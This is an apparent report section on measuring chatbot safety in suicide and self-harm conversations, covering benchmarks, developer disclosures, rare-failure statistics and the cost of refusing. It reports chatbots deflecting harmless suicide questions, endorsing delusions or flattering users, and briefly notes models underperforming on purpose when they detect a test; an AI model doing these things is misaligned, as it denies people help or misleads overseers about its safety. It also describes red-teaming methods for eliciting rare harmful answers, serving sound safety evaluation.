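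Whether a common rubric is justified depends on whether the frameworks disagree about the worst failures or mostly about what makes a good answer better. K-Bench offers a hint, since pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of a user's suicide risk only 65.7% of the time but agreed on 98.2% of items about the chatbot's clinical judgement. The 98.2% figure is less impressive than it looks because chatbots almost always did well on those items, and two raters who each approved a random 99% of answers would agree about 98% of the time.

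A reasonable compromise is to use one common rubric for failures that any clinician would call dangerous, such as endorsing a suicide plan or discouraging someone from seeking help, and to report more contested qualities separately under each framework. Before relying on the common rubric, testers should check that clinicians from all three traditions agree on it, and a panel from one employer isn't enough to show that.

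### Combining the scores

VERA-MH reports no overall score. For each dimension, it gives the share of relevant conversations that received each grade, leaving out conversations without risk because they would lower the failure rate. K-Bench has an overall score and a separate risk score, which combines clinical judgement with *risk exploration*, the questions a chatbot asks to find out how much danger someone is in. Across 125 combinations of model and settings, overall scores ranged from 81 to 99, while risk scores ranged from 52 to 96.

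Much of the difference comes from risk exploration, where scores ranged from 22 to 93. The leading models scored close to the maximum on supportive conversation and most other dimensions. A chatbot can therefore sound kind and earn a high overall score but still fail to ask whether someone is about to act. The overall score tracks the risk score, with a correlation of 0.88, but the two can differ widely for a single model. One version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 91st overall and 41st on risk. Someone choosing a chatbot for people in crisis should care more about the risk ranking.

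Even a risk score is an average, and a single run can miss a failure that another run would reveal. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, offers a way to measure this, called *worst-at-k*. The tester samples *k* answers to the same question, keeps the lowest score, and averages those lowest scores over all questions. Two invented assistants, E and F, show the difference it can make:

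| Assistant | Scores on every question | Mean | Worst-at-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | always 90 | 90 | 90 |
| F | 95 in 19 answers out of 20, 0 in the other | 90.25 | 42 |

F has a slightly better mean score. But there is a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that at least one of its 16 answers scores zero, so its expected worst score is about 42 (0.44 × 95). A patient who asks once will probably be fine with F, but a hospital that recommends it to thousands of patients should prefer E.

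Worst-at-k is good at exposing an unreliable assistant, but a rare catastrophe barely changes the score. If F gave a zero only once in 10,000 answers, its worst-at-16 score would be 94.8 and it would look better than E. The final average over questions also hides failures. If five questions in 1,000 always had a worst answer of zero and all the others stayed at 95, the score would fall by less than half a point. Testers should therefore also publish the number of questions on which the worst answer was dangerous.

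The mental health simulations run each profile only a few times. The VERA-MH team recommends two conversations per profile, and the nine-chatbot audit ran three for each pairing of profile and chatbot. If a chatbot fails with a given profile in 5% of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% with two conversations and about 14% with three.

### Checking against real conversations

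Testers can avoid doubts about simulated users by reading real users' conversations. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and benefits from a good result, so how they looked for failures matters a great deal.

A grading model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had given crisis resources without any prompt from the classifier. The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session, another promised to contact someone but got no hotline number, and the third said afterwards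 that the urge had passed.

The researchers give a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. The same three failures are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations. The 3.75% figure is the relevant one for judging how well the chatbot copes when the classifier fails.

These rates leave out conversations that the grading model failed to flag. To look for those, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged. They found six with signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The model had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. This was the right check to run, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such conversations that the model detects runs from 54% to 100%.

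The audit also counted a conversation as handled if the chatbot gave crisis resources. That count, like the referrals in the Raine case, doesn't show whether the rest of the conversation was safe. The results for Ash also may not carry over to ChatGPT, because Ash's users chose a product made for mental health support.

The same researchers evaluated Ash and six general-purpose models on four public tests. On two of them, every system scored close to 100%, so those tests no longer distinguish between good systems. On another, Ash produced potentially harmful content in 6.2% of answers, and the general-purpose models did so in 18% to 52%. A developer that published only its results on the easier tests could truthfully report a nearly perfect score.

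### What developers disclose

For the GPT-5.6 self-harm simulations of August 2026, OpenAI published the share of acceptable messages and said the fall from the previous model was statistically significant. It did not publish the number of turns, the worst conversation or a confidence interval. For the same models, it reported average HealthBench scores but no worst-at-k score. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in the product, which is sensible because most people use those settings.

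OpenAI already reports more detail for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, than for self-harm simulations. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes a multi-turn jailbreak test only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks. The card also gives confidence intervals for a fixed set of attacks. For example, GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.3% of the attacks involving severe violence, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.9% to 99.5%. OpenAI could similarly publish the share of simulated users in its self-harm tests who received no dangerous answer in any of *n* conversations.

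The GPT-6 card also describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of them. These tests represent people who disclose distress indirectly better than tests with one explicit message do.

Anthropic usually tests the model on its own. According to *Protecting well-being of users*, its suicide and self-harm evaluations leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. On single messages with a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.7%. Those models date from 2025, and results on single messages are weak evidence of how a model handles a long conversation.

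Results for newer Claude models are less uniform. Anthropic disclosed some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, and wrote that changes to its app's system prompt had largely fixed them. Those changes may not reach people who use the same models through another company's app. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. That comparison covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show whether the self-harm regressions persisted. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to the previous model over several turns, except that its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when a user wanted to make a risky activity safer.

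Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash, for its evaluation approach. Google's *An update on our mental health work* says Gemini should connect people in crisis with human support, encourage them to seek help, and avoid validating urges to self-harm or confirming false beliefs. These aims are close to the VERA-MH rubric, so Google could grade Gemini against them and publish how often it falls short.

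## Estimating failures too rare to show up in a test

Simulated tests of chatbots usually contain a few hundred or a few thousand conversations, so a failure that happens once in a million conversations will almost never appear in them. If a test finds no failures, a developer can calculate how common such a failure might be. Newer methods estimate its probability before anyone has observed it. But all these calculations rely on assumptions about which conversations the assistant will have, which are harder to check than the arithmetic.

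### The rule of three

Suppose an assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* conversations that are independent of one another. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 3%.

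If a chatbot completes *n* test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may also be much lower, so the bound is not a best guess. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then need about 4.7 million conversations.

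If 1.2 million people at risk each had one conversation a week with a service, a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate would allow up to 3,600 failed conversations a week, while a rate of one in a million would mean about one.

Another way to judge a clean test is by how much it should change someone's mind. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a developer that says it has halved a failure rate, and a test of 520 prompts that finds no failures. If the old rate was 1%, this result is about 14 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, which is good evidence of improvement. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. If the old rate was below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds that the developer's claim is true. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common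 failures but far too small for rare ones, which seems right.

### Conversations that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, but testers often run the same simulated user many times. An assistant that handles one conversation with a simulated teenager well will probably handle the next one with the same teenager well too, so the second conversation adds less information than a conversation with someone new.

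Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the usual formula to language-model data. For *n* conversations, with *m* from each profile:

effective number of conversations = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the within-profile correlation, the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between profiles. The correction has no effect when *ρ* is 0. If *ρ* is 1, all conversations with a profile end the same way, so each profile counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about groups of related test questions.

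Take 10,000 clean conversations from 100 profiles, with a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the test is worth about 480 independent conversations. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.6%. Other designs with the same correlation give very different results:

| Profiles | Conversations per profile | Total | Effective number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
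| 100 | 2 | 200 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 | 0.62% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.60% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 8,333 | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Increasing the number of conversations from 10,000 to a million with the same 100 profiles barely lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. Spreading the original 10,000 over 5,000 profiles lowers it about seventeenfold. A developer with money for more testing should therefore spend it on new profiles, provided they really differ. Five versions of one case report that differ only in age and income may pass or fail together, much as five runs of one profile would.

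The overall failure rate would be 0.6%, for example, if the assistant failed 3% of user profiles in one conversation out of five and never failed the rest. The within-profile correlation would then be about 0.2. A test of 100 random profiles would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of including none of the affected profiles, in which case it would find no failures however many conversations it ran.

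The correction is approximate when a test finds no failures. If the risk followed a beta distribution, varying smoothly between profiles instead of being concentrated in a few, the same correlation would give a bound of about 0.2%. A developer also can't measure the correlation between failures in a test that has none. It has to use a value from milder failures or an earlier model, and should show how the bound changes if that value is wrong.

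### What aircraft and car engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with aircraft control software, which is typically required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure was over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

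Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no other information should believe after a period *t*₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours of operation without failure give only an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Someone who already has strong grounds for confidence can conclude more, but most of their confidence then comes from those grounds rather than from the test.

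Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years, if the test had an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

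The last result matters for developers that advertise improvements. By the same formula, if an old model fails in exactly one in a million conversations and a new model fails 20% less often, a test needs about 124 million conversations with the new model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two rare rates takes many more conversations than putting an upper bound on one.

Chatbot testers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Butler and Finelli found that testing takes less time when a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can feed them in quickly. For a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the testing time fell from a million years to 16 days. If a simulated conversation cost ten cents to run and grade, 3 million of them would cost $300,000,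 which a large developer could afford. It is harder to find enough different and realistic people to simulate.

In December 2025, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the mileage calculation treats a car as if nothing were known about it except the miles it has driven. The contributor argued that engineers should ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. The objection is fair, since no one builds a car without precautions, and a chatbot's developer also knows something about its model before testing. But Littlewood and Strigini require strong prior beliefs to have a scientific basis of their own. For a language model, the prior evidence is mostly the record of earlier models and the training method, and neither comes close to supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

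The record of earlier models also becomes less useful when the developer changes something. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the software needs a long run without failure after each one before anyone can be confident that it did no damage. If a developer finds a dangerous answer, retrains the model and reruns the same conversations, a clean result shows that the repair worked on those conversations, but it doesn't count as a fresh sample.

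Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because faults that show up often get repaired first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini compared the total testing time for one military command system with the average time to its next failure. The testing time was 22 times that average after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. This supports the worry that an assistant's average error rate can fall while its worst failures remain. However, training a model on one bad answer may also improve many others, unlike repairing one fault in ordinary code.

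### Why separate safeguards may fail together

A developer might avoid testing millions of conversations by adding a second safeguard. If the assistant mishandles one crisis in 1,000, and a separate classifier also misses one in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. Testers could check each rate with a few thousand conversations.

That multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. Aircraft engineers had hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams don't copy each other's mistakes, because some inputs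 are hard for every version.

The same is likely for people in distress. Both the assistant and the classifier could miss someone who describes self-harm in a private code, as one user of the mental health chatbot Ash did. If the classifier misses one in ten of the crises that the assistant mishandles, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the rate we get by multiplying the two separate failure rates. Adding the classifier still reduces failures, but a developer has to test the two safeguards together to estimate the combined rate.

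### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Testers can study a failure that a message rarely triggers by sampling many answers to that message. Angell and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and exposed failures that a single answer to each request had missed. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, for a total of more than 3 million answers from one small model.

To reduce the cost, they used *importance sampling*. The idea is to draw answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which produces harmful answers often, and then correct for the fact that the real model produces them rarely. For a given message, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

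(1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *k* is the number of answers, *x*ᵢ is one of them, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the real model would write it, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe copy would. The grader sets *h*(*x*ᵢ) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all *k* answers.

Suppose the real model answers a message harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe copy does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the real model has a 95% chance of containing no failures, while 500 from the unsafe copy would include about 250 harmful answers. If each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model, the estimate of the real model's failure rate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or the correct one in 10,000. In practice this ratio differs from answer to answer, and the estimate is accurate only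 if it doesn't vary too much.

The researchers made the unsafe copy by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then shifting that activity towards the unsafe side while the model wrote. A copy that is too extreme writes things the original model almost never would, so they kept the two close, partly by letting the original finish the answers. The estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for harmless but leading questions, where it measured how often models made things up or told users what they wanted to hear. Telling users what they want to hear is close to the failure that matters when a user describes a delusion.

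The experiment doesn't check the method's smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The brute-force estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those answers was a failure. The unsafe copy may also fail in different ways from the real model. If the copy writes openly harmful instructions but the real model's typical failure is a warm reply that quietly endorses a plan, most runs will underestimate the risk.

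The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude unless the developer cooperates. Newer methods relax some of the requirements. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw answers only from the original model and regularly shift effort to the half-written answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits a rare event into stages. If one answer in 100 reaches the first level of danger, one in 100 of those reaches the second, and one in 100 of those reaches the third, the overall probability is one in a million. Testers only need to estimate probabilities of 1%, though.

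All these methods reduce the number of answers a test needs per message, but not the number of different messages or people it needs. Small differences between messages can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, so even an exact estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request in 25 innocent ways, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B to one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst one.

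### Forecasting the worst message

Jones and colleagues account for differences between messages. They use the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred test messages to forecast the highest probability among many thousands. Much of the risk comes from a few messages with unusually high probabilities. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast rare floods, which can often extrapolate the top of a distribution beyond the data.

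The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, such as the top 1% or the top 0.1%. If the tail behaves as the theory predicts, the points lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the number of messages they expect in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

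Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, the threshold for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the threshold for the top 0.1% is 10⁻⁴. A straight line on the converted scale means that the exponent moves toward zero by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in messages, here by a third. It goes from −6 to −4, then to about −2.7 and −1.8. The worst of 100,000 messages should therefore have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer, although no message in the test came near that.

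The researchers tested the method on 2024 versions of Claude, using queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

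Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues replaced the single sentence with their own estimates of all harmful answers and used them to predict the worst risk among unseen messages. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the test and the unseen set, so nearly every request appeared in both. This shows that the forecast works for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting failures on new subjects.

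The longest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test messages to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extension, which they argue requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But Butler and Finelli warned that a model of failures that works at moderate rates may not work at extreme ones, where nobody can check it. A new type of failure could begin just beyond the tested range. It makes sense to act on a forecast that predicts trouble, but a reassuring one is weak evidence of safety.

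### What the estimates leave out

Angell and colleagues studied single messages, and most of the queries Jones and colleagues used were attempts to get forbidden information. Neither team tested long conversations with vulnerable people. Importance sampling could in principle cover whole conversations if another model played the user. But the correction factors for each reply are multiplied together, so their product varies more as the conversation gets longer, and a handful of samples can determine the estimate. The estimate's accuracy would also depend on how realistically the model played the user.

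A second gap is that the mix of users can change. Jones and colleagues assume that test and real messages come from the same distribution, and say they didn't study cases where the distributions differ. Suppose an assistant fails people with psychosis in one conversation in 1,000 and everyone else in one in a million. If people with psychosis have 0.1% of the conversations, the overall failure rate is about two per million. If their share rises to 1%, perhaps because friends recommend the assistant or a clinic closes, the rate rises to about 11 per million even though the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini likewise noted that the reliability of ordinary software can differ greatly from one user to another.

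The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Kaur points out that models can underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation. If a model is careful whenever it recognises a test, the results of all the test conversations share a hidden cause, and 3 million conversations may be no better evidence about real use than a few.

Grader error is easy to correct for if it is random. A grader that misses one dangerous answer in five raises the rule-of-three bound only from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. But if the grader always misses the same kind of answer, such as gentle encouragement of a delusion, more conversations won't reveal the problem. Having it judge the same answer again may not help much, because its mistakes tend to repeat. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments of the same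 item. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judgments provide less information than two independent ones.

False alarms are also a problem. If a grader wrongly flags one safe conversation in 1,000, and the assistant fails once in a million, a test of 3 million conversations will produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures. Clinicians would have to read all of them to find the real failures. The definition of failure also affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. A developer that publishes such a forecast should state which definition it used.

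None of these methods can estimate how often a dangerous answer leads to an injury, because simulated users can't be hurt. Suppose an assistant gives 100 dangerous answers a week. That would mean one death a week if one in 100 of those answers contributes to a death, but about one death in 19 years if one in 100,000 does. Even an excellent estimate of the number of dangerous answers wouldn't narrow that range.

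### What a developer can claim from tests alone

A developer can make a truthful claim about a defined set of conversations. For example, it might report that it ran two conversations with each of 5,000 simulated people and that its grader found no dangerous answers. It could then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate for such people is below 0.04%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between the results of each person's two conversations. Readers could question how it chose the people, the correlation or the grader. If the developer had also checked its simulated people against real conversations, it could cautiously extend the claim to real users.

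A developer can't use the same test to claim that fewer than one in a million people at risk will get a dangerous answer, or that the assistant causes fewer than a certain number of deaths. A forecast from the worst test messages can give a rough estimate of how many people at risk will get a dangerous answer, but the developer should present it as a forecast and say that such forecasts have been far off in the past. To support a firm claim about rates this low, the developer needs evidence from outside the test, such as limits built into the product and records of real use.

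Tests are better at showing that a rare failure exists. If testers can reproduce a dangerous answer, they have proved that the assistant is capable of giving it, which no clean test can rule out. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts on an assistant whose failure rate is either one in 100,000 or one in 200,000. A clean test leaves the odds between the two rates almost unchanged, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. For the gravest harms, a developer will therefore usually learn more by having clinicians and skilled testers search for failures than by adding another 10,000 routine conversations. The search won't show how common the failures are, but it will give the developer specific failures to fix.

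## Comparing the harm with what would happen without the assistant

A developer can find and fix dangerous answers without learning whether its assistant causes more deaths than it prevents. That depends on the *baseline*, what would have happened to the same people without the assistant. Some would have called a friend or seen a doctor, and others would have had nobody to talk to. If the assistant helps far more people than it hurts, it may be better to repair it after a fatal failure than to withdraw it.

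### The case for counting everyone

The argument for judging by averages is strongest when the average measures what happens to people rather than how many answers are approved. A death is equally bad whoever dies, so a developer should choose the design that leaves the fewest people dead or badly injured. Someone the assistant talks out of suicide counts as much as someone it fails, although only the second case is likely to lead to a news story or a lawsuit.

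The shortage of professional care makes this argument more persuasive. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9% of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that the median wait for psychiatric services in the United States is 43 to 67 days. For someone on a waiting list, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, so an assistant could be much worse than a good therapist and still leave them better off.

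A rule aimed only at the worst answers can also lead to deaths. A chatbot can most reliably avoid dangerous answers about suicide by refusing to discuss it. Suppose a strict rule prevents ten deaths a year by ending a million conversations with distressed people. If more than one in 100,000 of those people then dies because the conversation stopped, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. A test that counts only dangerous answers would miss these deaths, so the rule would appear completely successful.

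The argument's weak point is that it depends on an estimate of how many people the assistant saves, and counting deaths among its users can't provide one.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

If about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is roughly the worldwide rate, then the expected number among 800 million users is

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

whatever the assistant does. That is about 1,400 a week. Since these are weekly users, nearly all of them would have used the chatbot shortly before they died. Relatives could find a recent conversation on the phone of someone whose death had nothing to do with it.

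The psychiatrist Thomas Insel writes in *Chatbot Safety* that, with so many users showing signs of suicidal intent, nobody should be surprised that some die. He adds that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. People seek treatment when they are already ill, so this figure doesn't show that treatment causes suicide. Distressed people may likewise turn to chatbots, so a higher death rate among heavy users wouldn't prove that chatbots cause harm.

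A 1% change in either direction would be about 720 lives a year, but it would be almost impossible to detect in the total. Users differ from the world population in age, country and health, so their underlying rate is probably not exactly 9. If it were 8 or 10, the expected number of deaths would shift by 8,000, about eleven times as much as the 1% change.

Total deaths also don't show harm that is outweighed by benefits. If an assistant contributed to 500 deaths and prevented 1,220, there would be 720 fewer deaths overall, and even a perfect count would not reveal the 500. The base rate is therefore a good response to someone who cites the number of users who died, but it doesn't rebut a transcript that shows the assistant contributing to a death. Similarly, a hospital can't rebut evidence that a nurse gave one patient the wrong drug by showing that its overall death rate is normal.

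### What trials and surveys can detect

A randomised trial assigns chatbots by chance, which avoids the problem that distressed people choose to use them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or who had, or were at high risk of, an eating disorder.

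Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used Therabot. Their symptoms improved significantly, and they trusted the chatbot about as much as people trust a mental health professional. They also improved more than the control group, according to *Generative AI Chatbot Reduces Clinical-Level Mental Health Symptoms In Patients*. The researchers still concluded that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health, given how many high-risk situations it might encounter.

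This is evidence of benefit, but only for symptoms and only for a chatbot designed to provide therapy. The result is also an average, so it could hide two or three users who became much worse.

The trial could not have detected an effect on suicide. Among 210 people from the general population, the expected number of suicides in a full year is 0.02. A trial that compares two equal groups has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the number of deaths in the group without the chatbot is at least

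7.84 × (2 − *r*) ÷ *r*²,

where *r* is the fraction of suicides that the chatbot prevents. The size of the trial then depends on how often participants die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over a couple of years. The last column uses 3.5%.

| True effect on suicides | Deaths needed in the comparison group | People per group, general population, one year | People per group, high risk, two years |
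|---|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer | 47 | 520,000 | 1,300 |
| 20% fewer | 353 | 3.9 million | 10,000 |
| 1% fewer | 156,000 | 1.7 billion | 4.5 million |

A trial in the general population could not detect a 1% effect, since its two groups would need 3.4 billion people, but a trial among people at high risk could detect a 20% effect. Developers of popular assistants have enough such users, even if the people their detectors flag die at a tenth of Litman's rate, which would require each group to be ten times larger. They could randomly assign two promising safeguards and compare the results. The hard part would be finding out who died, which would require linking accounts to death records and would clearly intrude on users' privacy.

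User surveys are much easier to run but are less informative. Insel cites a RAND survey in which 13.1% of young people, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, had used a chatbot for mental health advice. About 93% of these users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. That is a reason to take the benefits seriously, since so many people would be unlikely to keep returning to something useless. But a survey can't include anyone who has died, and a user whose delusion the chatbot endorsed may also call it helpful.

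Neither the trial nor the survey shows whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Insel calls the evidence on effectiveness thin, and that seems true of the evidence on suicide.

### The cost of refusing

Evidence on over-refusal is also indirect. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash, the mental health chatbot whose conversations they audited, and to six general-purpose models. They recorded how often each one answered directly. Clinicians had rated the questions' risk, from requests for statistics or general facts to questions whose answers could help someone carry out an attempt.

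| Clinicians' rating of the question | Ash | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| very low risk | 5% | 100% |
| low risk | 27% | 89–93% |
| medium risk | 18% | 62–69% |
| high risk | 0% | 34–79% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never directly answered questions of very high risk. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, almost entirely because of one question.

Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, but it rarely answered the safest ones directly either. Someone who cares only about the worst answers would prefer Ash, though a worried parent or a student with a factual question might get more from a GPT-5 model. The models from DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot fell in between on the safest questions, answering 36% to 63% of them directly, and gave almost no direct answers to high-risk ones. So a model can be careful with high-risk questions without deflecting nearly all the safest ones.

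An indirect answer isn't always a refusal. Ash may have asked why the person wanted to know, as a therapist might. The test also didn't track whether anyone stopped looking for help. It shows that caution can extend to harmless questions, but it doesn't measure how many deaths this causes.

Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis, which may itself be a harm. They also report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Others, especially in minority groups at higher risk of police violence, have reason to fear an emergency response. If an assistant will only repeat a helpline number, these people may leave the conversation.

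Helpline numbers are a weak substitute for conversation. Insel writes that there is little evidence that showing one works. In the only study of uptake he knew of, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody checked whether they called. This is a reason to add something to the number, such as a direct connection to a crisis service, rather than leave it out, since an assistant can give the number and keep talking.

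### The same dispute about self-driving cars

Lawyers and engineers have had a similar argument about self-driving cars, with much better data. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that a fleet's overall record should satisfy its maker's duty of safe design. The idea is attractive because every car in a fleet can run the same software, so thousands of cars in effect share one driver's record.

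In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because cars roll through stop signs.

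Koopman and Widen have two objections. The first concerns negligence, which means taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would. As Koopman (2024) put it in a talk, safe drivers don't get free passes to run red lights. The second concerns moving risk from one group to another. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

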